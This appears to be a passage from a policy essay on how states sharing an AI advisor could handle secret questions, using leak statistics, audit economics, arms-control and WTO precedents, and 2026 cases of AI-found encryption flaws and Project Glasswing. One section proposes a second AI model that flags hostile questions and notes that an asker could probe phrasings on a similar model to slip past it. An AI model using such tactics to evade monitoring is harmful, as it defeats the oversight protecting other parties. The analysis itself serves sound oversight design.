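Every additional reader is another possible source of a leak. If each of n readers has the same yearly probability p of leaking, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking within a year, a group of 50 has a 39% chance of a leak in that time. A larger group is also more likely to include somebody who recognises a hostile question. The table compares the two effects, assuming that each reader independently has a 20% chance of recognising one. The 1% and 20% figures are illustrative.

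| Readers | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years | At least one reader recognises the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 22% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 89% |
| 25 | 22% | 72% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Almost 100% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten readers. Going from 10 to 50 readers adds only about 11 percentage points to the chance of recognition but roughly quadruples the chance of a leak within a year. A compartment should therefore have few readers, chosen for their ability to understand the answers.

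Assuming that readers are independent overstates the chance that at least one will recognize a clue. Ten officials in one ministry have similar training and may all miss the same clue, so five readers from different members could be more useful. Leaks can also have a common cause. An intruder in a ministry's computer system could obtain everything the ministry's readers had received, however loyal they were.

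Any leak of the grid answer is harmful, whereas leaking the radar answer to B would help to expose A. But if the only other readers are ten officials in C and D, the chance of any leak within a year is about 10%, and the leaked answer might go to someone other than B. That risk is far too low to deter A.

### Who should see the radar question

Suppose A asks how to blind B's radars, and only A, C and D, as members of one compartment, see the answer. B doesn't learn about the weakness, so it doesn't fix it. If C is a close friend of B, it can warn B on the first day, and the compartment works well. If C and D are indifferent to B and want A's goodwill, they may keep quiet. If they are B's rivals, they can use the method themselves, and the rule has increased the number of potential attackers from one to three. A would have a strong reason to choose partners that dislike B.

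C and D could also protect A from punishment. Suppose the five members have equal votes, a penalty needs a two-thirds vote, and A cannot vote on its own conduct. Three of the other four must then support the penalty, so C and D can block it together even if B discovers the plan.

The members could choose A's two fellow readers by lot to stop A from picking its friends, but B would then be in the group only half the time. Even if B always recognised and reported the misuse when included, the chance of immediate recognition would be only 50% unless another reader was also willing to speak up. The deterrence model requires 55% at the lower rate of gain.

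B should be in the compartment automatically because the answer could harm its property. B can also use the full answer to repair its radars. C, D and E do not need the method, but one of them, chosen by lot, could read the question and serve as a witness if A later denied asking it. The same principle gives different groups for the other two questions.

| A's question | Who receives the full answer | Who else is told |
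|---|---|---|
| Battery formula | A | The others see only a short summary |
| A's own grid | A, and D if their grids are connected | The others see only a short summary |
| B's radars | A and B | A witness reads the question but not the method |

This arrangement has a weakness if A owns the same type of radar and has an innocent reason to ask, because sending B the full answer would show B how to blind A's radars. When several members own the same equipment, the advisor could advise all the owners on repairs without giving any of them a working method of attack.

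A harder problem arises if A splits its plan into several questions that each look harmless. Need-to-know compartments could make the plan easier to hide, because C, D and E might each receive only one of the answers. B might receive none, because no single answer threatens its property.

The same small group should read all of A's questions on defence, whatever their specific subject, so that it can spot a plan split across several questions. These readers would learn a lot about A's weaknesses, so A would reasonably want some say in choosing them. Members could let A reject one or two candidates, much as lawyers can reject jurors, but not choose the rest.

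## Opening the record only when a dispute arises

Disclosure on dispute preserves more secrecy than any other hybrid rule. Only the asker reads an answer unless a trigger requires someone to open the sealed record, which holds the questions and answers that members have not released. If no dispute arises, A's battery formula and the weak points in its grid stay private permanently. The radar question also stays private, unless B finds some other reason to suspect A.

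### The parts of the rule

A treaty with this rule must specify who may complain, how much suspicion a complaint needs, who opens the record, who then sees it and what happens after a refusal. These rules differ across three existing systems. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one government can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice search of a suspected site in another member state. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection when a state's reports leave doubts about its nuclear material. Governments can bring trade complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

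| | Challenge inspection | Special inspection | WTO dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | Any member state | The IAEA itself | Any member government |
| Suspicion needed | A stated concern about a particular site | The state's information is not enough for the agency to do its work | A claim that another member broke an agreement, without proof at the start |
| Who looks | International inspectors | International inspectors | A panel, usually of three people |
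| Who learns the result | All member states, though the inspected state may cover unrelated secrets | The agency's governing board | Both sides see the evidence, and the public sees the ruling |
| What follows a refusal | Loss of rights in the organisation, or referral to the United Nations | Referral to the UN Security Council | The panel may count the refusal against the member |

Who may complain matters a great deal. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, has trained inspectors who cannot act on their own suspicions. Its director-general reminded governments of this in a speech to its Executive Council and noted that allegations of chemical weapons use were growing (OPCW, 2025). The IAEA does not have to wait for a government. A shared advisor's secretariat should have the same freedom, because a member may keep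 quiet about a hostile question for diplomatic reasons.

The level of suspicion required to open the record should depend on what the complainant would receive. Members would reasonably insist on strong evidence if B's complaint gave B the full text of A's answers, but a weak suspicion could be enough if a neutral reader opened the answers and told B only whether they contained a threat to B. Opening the record and releasing it should therefore be separate steps, and B should receive the radar answer only after the reader has confirmed the threat.

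Refusal is a smaller problem for an advisor than for an arms inspector. A state can lock an inspector out of a factory, but A does not hold the record, so it cannot withhold it. A can still refuse to explain itself, for example by not saying whether it owns the type of radar it asked about.

### Why checking a few answers can be enough

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which one party knows something that the other can learn only through a costly check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a firm that raises money for a project and alone knows how much the project earned. If nobody checks, the firm will pay the smallest amount its contract allows, so the payment in unchecked cases has to be a fixed sum. The best contract with predictable checks resembles an ordinary loan. The firm pays the fixed sum when it does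 well, and pays for an audit only when it reports that it cannot pay that sum. A successful firm gains nothing by falsely reporting that it cannot pay, because the report triggers an audit.

Townsend also gave an example in which checking only some of the poor reports, chosen at random, was better for both sides. Mookherjee and Png (1989) extended the point in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, a study of taxpayers whose incomes the government can observe at a cost. In very general circumstances, the government does best to audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers it finds were truthful.

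For example, suppose a project is equally likely to earn 100 in a good year or 40 in a bad one. The borrower owes 60 after a good year and 30 after a bad one, and a check costs the lender 10. After a good year, an honest borrower keeps 40. A borrower who falsely reports a bad year keeps 70 if the lender doesn't check and nothing if the lender does. If the lender checks with probability p, lying earns the borrower 70 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 40 once p exceeds about 43%.

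The reward further reduces the number of checks needed. Suppose the lender charges 36 after an unchecked report of a bad year and 20 when a check confirms it. Honest borrowers still pay 30 on average, but an unchecked liar now keeps only 64, so checking about 38% of these reports is enough.

| Rule | Share of bad-year reports checked | Average yearly cost of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Check every report, good or bad | 100% | 10 |
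| Check every report of a bad year | 100% | 5 |
| Check some reports of a bad year at random | 43% | 2.1 |
| Check at random and charge honest borrowers less when checked | 38% | 1.9 |

Random checks work here because a liar who is caught loses far more than the lie would have gained. If the lender could collect only the original 60, the borrower would lie whenever the chance of a check was below 100%. With a shared advisor, the other parties likewise need to impose a penalty beyond disclosure. Making A hand over the radar answer after a random check would not deter A, because A would be no worse off than if it had never asked.

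The theory also depends on somebody making a report that a check can prove false. Under a plain dispute rule, A reports nothing, so there is no statement to prompt a check. Members could fix this by requiring A to declare the subject of each question and whose property it concerns. If an opened answer contradicted the declaration, that would itself be an offence, and easier to prove than hostile intent.

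Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits* that once the threat of a check has made people honest, the checker has little reason to pay for one. Outsiders can hardly tell whether random checks are really happening, because a month without any may be chance. For an AI advisor, software could randomly choose which entries to open and publish the entry numbers, so that members could count the openings without reading the answers.

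### Inspection powers that governments leave unused

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and July 2025. No state had used the convention's separate procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons either. Later reports give no sign that this has changed. FDD (2026), an American think tank that favours more pressure on Russia, noted in February that members had asked Moscow to clarify its suspected chemical weapons programme but had started no formal OPCW investigation. Kayhan Life reported on a letter in which activists called on governments to seek a challenge inspection of Iran if its explanations are inadequate. It described the tool as "rarely used", although no state had requested such an inspection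 by July 2025.

The IAEA's power to carry out special inspections has a slightly longer history, but it led to only one inspection, which the inspected state had invited. In 1992 Romania's new government asked the agency to clear up questions about secret nuclear work under the dictatorship that had fallen in 1989. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites in North Korea, after its measurements of plutonium did not match the country's account and American satellite images suggested hidden waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported the refusal to the Security Council, but the inspectors did not get in.

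Governments have several reasons not to complain. A complaint may reveal how the complainant learned of the offence, which is Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemma. It is also a public accusation, and the accused state may respond by demanding to inspect the accuser's laboratories. If inspectors find nothing in a guilty state, that state can present the result as proof of innocence.

An inspection can find no violation and still leave a dispute unresolved, as happened at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that OPCW inspectors visited the centre twice in 2017, under a special arrangement for Syria, and saw no violations of the convention. But Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit, partly because it obtained a postponement, and the inspectors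 did not see every area. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people, the United States, Britain and France bombed Barzah and two other sites. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

Governments also have milder options. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. A state that thinks it has been attacked can invite inspectors to its own territory instead of demanding entry to another state's. Similarly, B could ask whether the advisor had helped anyone attack B's type of radar, without naming a suspect.

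Some of these obstacles would be smaller for an advisor. A cannot empty the sealed record in the five weeks before a reader arrives, so a search that finds nothing would mean more than it did at Barzah. B would still hesitate to request a search if giving its reason could expose a spy in A's defence ministry. Letting B request a search about its own property without giving a reason would solve this.

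#### Whether an unused power can still deter

Defenders of these powers reply that the possibility of an inspection may deter cheating even if nobody requests one. In the loan example, the threat of a check changes what the borrower reports even in years without a check. A government considering a secret chemical plant has to allow for the chance that inspectors will arrive, and the statistics don't count plants that were never built.

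The reply is sound in theory, but an inspection power can also go unused because nobody dares to invoke it. If the threat of inspection is working, strong suspicions should be rare, and governments should respond to them with inspections. The chemical weapons record looks different. Researchers cited by Greengarden counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the Syrian civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government, which joined the convention in 2013. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026), a memo that argues for tougher action against Iran, reports that the United States has formally judged Iran to be in breach since 2018. Perhaps other governments were deterred, but many may never have wanted chemical weapons.

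A threat is also weaker if the preparations for carrying it out are incomplete. As of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter the country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies. The OPCW still trains its inspectors for challenge inspections every year. Members sharing an advisor could keep their own procedure working by opening a few answers every month, whether or not anyone complained.

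Punishment can be slow even when most governments agree. According to Stricker, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days in July 2020 to show compliance, and the full membership suspended Syria's rights in April 2021. Syria remained a member. An ultimatum of this kind needs the votes of two thirds of the 41-member council, on which Iran held a seat and a vice-chair's post in early 2026. At minimum, A should have no vote on whether to open its own record.

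### Trade disputes, which governments do bring

WTO members have brought more than 600 disputes since 1995, partly because trade offences are easier to see. A tariff appears in a published law, and a company that loses sales to a subsidised rival will press its government to complain. The consequences are also limited, since a government that loses normally has to change its policy but does not pay for past harm. Under the WTO's dispute rules, members should not treat a complaint as a hostile act. Close allies such as Canada and the United States regularly bring cases against each other.

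The procedure starts with talks between the two governments. If these fail, the complainant can ask for a panel without having to win a vote. The accused can delay the panel but cannot block it alone. An advisor's members could adopt the same rule, so that A's friends could not stop the record from being opened.

Panels often need figures that companies regard as trade secrets. A panel can adopt procedures that let only approved people read these figures, after promising secrecy. In the long disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, panels added a stricter category for the most sensitive business information, which approved readers could see only in secure rooms or on computers not connected to a network. The public version of a ruling leaves the confidential passages blank.

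Canada's dispute with Brazil over regional aircraft shows what can happen when the owner of the secrets is not satisfied with such protection. Brazil, home of the aircraft maker Embraer, complained that Canada was illegally subsidising the exports of Embraer's rival Bombardier. The panel asked Canada for details of the government financing behind one airline's purchase. Canada refused because it considered the panel's confidentiality procedures too weak. The panel did not hold the refusal against Canada and found that Brazil had not proved this part of its case.

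In August 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that governments have a duty to answer a panel's requests for information. If a government refuses, the panel may infer that the missing information would have damaged that government's case. The judges said they might well have drawn that inference about Canada, but they upheld the panel's decision not to because the panel had not exceeded its discretion. Canada therefore won the point, but later governments now knew that they could lose a case by refusing to answer.

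For an advisor, the inference would apply to explanations. Suppose a neutral reader finds the radar question and A says it was studying its own equipment. The reader asks A to prove that it owns such radars, and A declines on grounds of national security. B is then left with a suspicion it cannot prove, unless an inference rule makes A either show the evidence to a trusted reader or accept that the refusal will count against it. Such a rule is fair only if A has a safe way to show the evidence, so it should be adopted together with the protective procedures.

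The WTO is a less encouraging model for what happens after a ruling. Its Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking legal force by filing an appeal that no one can hear. If A could stall an advisor's dispute system in the same way, the expected penalty, L in the deterrence model, would fall towards zero however often members complained.

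### Two disputes over AI records

Courts have had to decide when to open a very large record of questions to an AI. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations brought similar claims. They wanted to examine ChatGPT conversations to see how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The general duty to keep new logs ended that September, but OpenAI had to retain the logs it had saved under the order.

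The parties then disputed which conversations the news organisations could read. The news organisations had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Conversations that contained no copied articles were also relevant, because they could support or weaken OpenAI's fair use defence. A confidentiality order from the court limited who could read the logs and for what purpose.

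A dispute rule for an advisor needs a complete record from the beginning. If the advisor deleted old answers, there would be nothing to examine when someone complained a year later. Keeping everything can harm users even if nobody opens the record, since in this case users who had deleted private chats lost the protection they expected. The case is also a reason not to let the accused choose the extracts, because A would naturally show B only its most innocuous questions about radar.

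Two features of the case would suit a shared advisor badly. The news organisations wanted to know what ChatGPT produced, so the judges could protect its users by removing their names, but B needs to know who asked. The process would also be far too slow, since two years passed between the lawsuit and the ruling that upheld access to the sample. A court has to hear arguments about relevance, burden and privacy that an advisor's members could settle in their treaty.

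A mathematical dispute in 2026 raised a different worry that the keeper of the record might use the questions in it. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months. OpenAI denied having seen the unpublished work and said his prompts could not have influenced its model.

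A neutral reader could test part of this disagreement by comparing Buckmaster's prompts with the data OpenAI used to train the model and with the instructions it gave the agents. This might show that no prompt reached the model, but it could not rule out that somebody at OpenAI had heard about the method in conversation and suggested it. Similarly, an advisor's record could prove what A asked and when, but not that A had learned nothing about B's radars elsewhere.

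Buckmaster knew about OpenAI's result because OpenAI published it. In the radar case, A would never announce a method for blinding radars, so B might have nothing to complain about until the radars failed.

### Questions that nobody has heard of

Late detection is the main weakness of disclosure on dispute. Under the deterrence model, if the first sign of misuse appears after six months, the others need an 81% chance of recognising what A did in order to deter it. If the sign appears after more than about eight and a half months, even certain recognition does not deter A, because the gains exceed the discounted penalty. At the higher rate of gain, the limit is about three months. A careful member would probably use its method late and in a way that looked like an equipment fault.

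An index of questions, with short entries like the earlier summaries, would help B see which questions to dispute. The index can be vaguer than a summary that has to expose misuse by itself. In the earlier example, five of the year's 20 questions about radar networks concerned radars the asker did not own, and one of the five was hostile. If B asked a neutral reader to open all five, the reader would find the hostile one but would also read four innocent answers. The other members would still see only the label.

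Random openings help when A describes its question falsely or B misses the entry, but on their own they require severe penalties. If the reader opens 10% of answers immediately and always recognises misuse, the penalty must exceed 1,080 to deter A, which is nine times the 120 A could gain. With a penalty of 100, the reader would have to open about 55% of answers, which is close to giving up secrecy.

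Like spot checks on summaries, they are much better at catching repeated misuse, such as a plan divided into many questions. Each question may look harmless alone, so the reader needs the right to open A's related questions whenever one seems odd. If a member asks hundreds of honest questions about its own grid, some of those will be opened too, and the reader will slowly learn a good deal about that grid.

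Readers have limited time, so the lottery should not treat all answers alike. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) studied an overseer who divides a resource among several claimants and can check only some of them. In the best scheme they found, claims above a cutoff enter a pool for random checks. An advisor could likewise put answers about weapons, concealment and other members' property in the pool and leave out most answers about battery research.

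Members could also let the second AI model, which checks the advisor's summaries, trigger complaints. It processes every question, so it could flag a hostile one without relying on a spy's report or a radar failure to reveal it. Suppose members ask 1,000 questions a year about defence, of which five are hostile, and the model flags 90% of the hostile ones and 2% of the rest. It would flag about 24 answers a year, of which four or five would be hostile. Human readers could study 24 answers carefully. If they recognised 90% of the hostile answers that reached them, the overall chance of recognition would be 81%, slightly above the 78% needed at the higher rate of gain if recognition is immediate.

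These rates are invented, and A would try to lower them by testing phrasings on a similar model of its own. But challenge inspections have gone unused because governments are reluctant to make accusations, and with an automatic complaint no government has to. It makes sense to use the model as the normal trigger and keep members' complaints and the lottery for cases it misses.

### Complaints made to fish for secrets

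If complaints are easy to make, a member may use them to learn about its competitors. C could claim that A's battery research threatens C's factories to try to see the formula. To prevent such abuse, the chemical convention lets its Executive Council stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of the Council's members consider the request frivolous or abusive. The Council can also consider making an abusive complainant pay. These safeguards are untested because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Strong penalties for failed complaints would also deter members with honest but uncertain suspicions, which is already the problem with challenge inspections.

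It is better to make fishing for information unrewarding. If the neutral reader tells C only that the answers contain no misuse, C learns almost nothing about A's battery. But the reader must not comment on the details of the complaint. For example, C could allege that A was planning to sabotage C's supply of a certain titanium compound. If the reader replied that A had asked about the compound only for its own battery, that would confirm C's guess about the chemistry.

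A member could still narrow down a secret by complaining repeatedly, or keep the readers too busy to notice the radar question. Each member could have a fixed number of free complaints a year about threats to its own people or property. Beyond that number, it would pay for any complaint that the reader judges groundless. An urgent warning from the checking model would not count towards the limit.

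Complaints should stay confidential until the reader finds misuse. If A learned at once that B had asked for a search about radars, A would know that B was worried about them, so B might prefer not to ask. A also has a legitimate interest in knowing when someone has read its secrets, so the reader could tell A some months later that the record had been opened, without naming the complainant.

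## Two cases from 2026 in which AI findings were released in stages

In 2026 AI companies twice had to decide who should learn about dangerous discoveries made with their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption, and told the US government before the public. Earlier in the year, Anthropic gave selected organisations a model that excelled at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their products before attackers had similar tools. These cases are the closest real examples of hybrid rules because both combined a delay, short public summaries and a group of better-informed insiders, although neither involved anyone hiding a hostile question.

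### The encryption warning

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies began private talks in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They reported this to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that all three did.

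EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography to October and OpenAI's to November. This standard helps protect bitcoin, bank transactions and some messaging services. The Chinese news site TMTPost, in *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞*, traced the account to unnamed people quoted by the *New York Times* on 7 December and said the companies had not responded to it directly.

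Meanwhile, a different discovery was causing rumours. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its research on post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026), an Anthropic researcher then posted a cryptic message on X. The message pointed to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement. Knodel (2026) observed in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that people took the existence of a group formed to give calm advice as a sign of catastrophe. Anthropic published the research on 30 November, and the group found no practical threat to the standards in use.

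The more serious warning came two days later, on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They did not name the companies or the algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the government's advice a few hours later, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed but could not yet give all the details.

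On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred to the NSA any questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. The *Financial Times* identified Anthropic and OpenAI the same day, and on 5 December the two companies confirmed its report, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

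The companies said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that they had found the weaknesses separately, reported them promptly and consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

| Who | What they knew | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The weakness and how it found it | October, according to press reports |
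| OpenAI | Much the same result | November, according to press reports |
| The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The companies' rapid progress, and later the weaknesses | From the summer; the companies have not dated their reports of the weaknesses |
| Cloudflare | Some details from a briefing | By 3 December |
| The NCSC | That the discovery was valid and affected algorithms in use | By 3 December |
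| The public | That AI companies had found something affecting current cryptography | 2 December |
| The public | Which companies had found it | 3 December from the press, 5 December from the companies |
| The public | Which type of cryptography it affected | 7 December, from the press only |
| The public | The method | No date set |

Prince wrote that researchers had given the industry time to act before any techniques became public, so he seems to expect publication eventually. But an embargo with no end date is hard to tell apart from ordinary secrecy, because nobody outside the group can say when it has lasted too long.

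### What the partial warning did

The NSA's warning first caused confusion because the agency had not said whether it was about the paper Anthropic had published two days earlier, which had turned out to be harmless in practice. Readers could reasonably have concluded that the agency was overreacting to old news. The NCSC clarified this after one day and the companies after three. One more sentence in the original warning would have prevented the confusion without helping an attacker. A shared advisor's summaries should therefore state whether an entry relates to anything already published.

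The official messages also seemed to conflict. The three agencies said in the joint statement that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in its own notice the same day. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

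The two statements are probably compatible. The NSA was addressing the operators of the most sensitive networks, whose secrets may still matter in ten years. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency believed adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Someone sending an ordinary bank payment has much less to fear from that. But readers had to work this out because the agencies had issued separate summaries for the two audiences without explaining the difference.

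On 4 December the South African news site TechCentral reported that bitcoin had fallen on fears about encryption while tokens marketed as quantum-safe surged. After the companies' joint statement the next day, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. Traders had to guess whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics that bitcoin uses, because the companies had not said. Anyone who had known about the weaknesses since October could have sold before the price fell. Members of a shared advisor would need to ban people who read sealed answers from trading on them.

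Later information showed that the danger was narrower than it had first appeared. In a joint statement, the companies ruled out any effect on the US government's post-quantum standards, and EconoTimes noted that the elliptic-curve finding did not show that bitcoin, banks or communications systems had been breached.

The press identified the companies within a day and the probable type of cryptography within five days, while the method was still secret. This suggests that insiders can keep a technical method secret for longer than the subject of a discovery, because the subject is easy to repeat and interests journalists. A week is a short test of the method's secrecy, though. Members designing a summary should assume that a subject known to dozens of insiders will become public anyway.

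The warning also led to earlier repairs. In June the White House had ordered important government systems to adopt post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030 for exchanging keys and the end of 2031 for digital signatures, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). After the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI brought their migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Newsroom America reported that Cloudflare would also migrate as early as 2027. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. A company can replace its systems faster than a country can, so the NCSC's later deadline does not necessarily mean that it was less worried.

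These repairs qualify the earlier argument that B cannot use a summary to fix its radars. Organisations could respond to the encryption warning without knowing the weakness, because a replacement based on different mathematics already existed. Similarly, B could switch after a one-line warning if it owned a second type of radar that worked on another principle. Summaries offer more protection when the members have agreed on a fallback in advance.

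### Arguments about how much to say

The companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They withheld the methods, restricted access to the findings and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. According to VandeHei, some American intelligence officials also worried that China could steal the work. Knodel, writing mainly about the post-quantum paper, gave a different reason for waiting. She argued that rumours could damage trust in secure communications more than the discoveries themselves could, and that commentators should have waited for experts to assess the research.

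However, the companies also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Other labs might find the same result independently, which weakens the case for a long delay, as it does with software flaws. If the press account is right, OpenAI matched most of Anthropic's result in at most about two months. Delaying the warning also put people at risk, because an adversary could have archived anything they sent with the weaker encryption between October and December. A short warning in October would have reduced this risk and revealed almost nothing about the method, although officials may have needed some of that time to confirm the finding.

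Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the disclosure. The Rupture Brief objected that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consulted. MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Newsroom America, blamed poor communication and thought the public was getting worse at telling alarming breakthroughs from harmless ones. Vegter (2026), in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, thought the scare was overblown and worried more about the NSA's attempt to control research.

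That attempt became public on 6 December. According to the Reuters report that Faisal relayed, the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research in the AI industry, limit commercial users' searches for weaknesses in encryption, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that large companies and independent experts thought such controls would harm national security. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quoted the objection that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

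VandeHei was more favourable, calling the government's handling of the episode "smart, proactive thinking", but he also compared the NSA's unpublicised scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. Both descriptions can be true, since the insiders got a warning out, apparently sooner than the companies expected, but outsiders could not judge whether they had chosen the right moment or withheld the right details.

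### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took a more structured approach with Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April. The project gave organisations that maintain important software access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new partners worked in more than 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and health care, and each had to meet security requirements before receiving access.

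Partners mostly searched their own software, so the organisation that could fix a flaw usually learned of it first. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and reported flaws to the maintainers. The public would normally receive the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one came earlier.

Until then, Anthropic published totals and a few examples. At launch it reported thousands of previously unknown flaws, and SoftwareReviews' *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* mentioned three that had been disclosed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In that update Anthropic posted no commitments for the undisclosed flaws. A commitment is a short published code that can later prove a sealed document was not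 altered, but does not reveal the document. If Anthropic had posted one for each flaw, readers could have checked months later that the flaws it published were ones it had recorded in May.

Anthropic did give a detailed count for the open-source projects.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by outside security firms or, in a few cases, by Anthropic | 1,752 |
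| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |
| Described in public advisories | 65 |

The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent without a full assessment, because the maintainers had asked for them directly.

The count has two lessons for a shared advisor. The first is that a human reader should check a machine-written label before members accuse anyone. Nearly four in ten of the assessed flaws that the model had rated as serious turned out to be less serious or not real. That is a good result for a search tool, but a shared advisor that wrongly labelled four in ten of its alarming summaries would cause many needless quarrels.

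The other concerns the people who receive a warning. Only 14% of the reported flaws had patches, partly because 45 days had passed since the launch, but also because some maintainers could not keep up and asked Anthropic to slow down. Sending B the full answer about its radars helps only if B has engineers free to act on it. A small member that received 40 warnings in a week would need help deciding which to deal with first, and perhaps extra time before other members saw the details.

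Outside testers broadly confirmed that the model was unusually capable. Anthropic reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic relayed these results and had a reason to choose flattering ones. Still, Mozilla's comparison is more informative than a total, which does not show how many of the same flaws an older model would have found.

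Expanding the project also increased the risk of a leak. If each insider has a 1% chance of leaking per year, as assumed earlier, going from 50 organisations to 200 raises the yearly chance of a leak from 39% to about 87%. However, a partner that searched only its own code could reveal only its own flaws, so a group can grow more safely when each insider sees only what it needs to repair. A leak of access to the model itself could still expose everybody.

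### A courtesy, not a right

The members of a shared advisor would own it jointly, so they would have a right to demand a warning. In these two cases, however, Anthropic and OpenAI owned their models and decided whom to tell, subject to pressure from their own government, and other states had no right to be told. Britain learned of the encryption weakness because the United States chose to share it, and Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA, as originator control would require.

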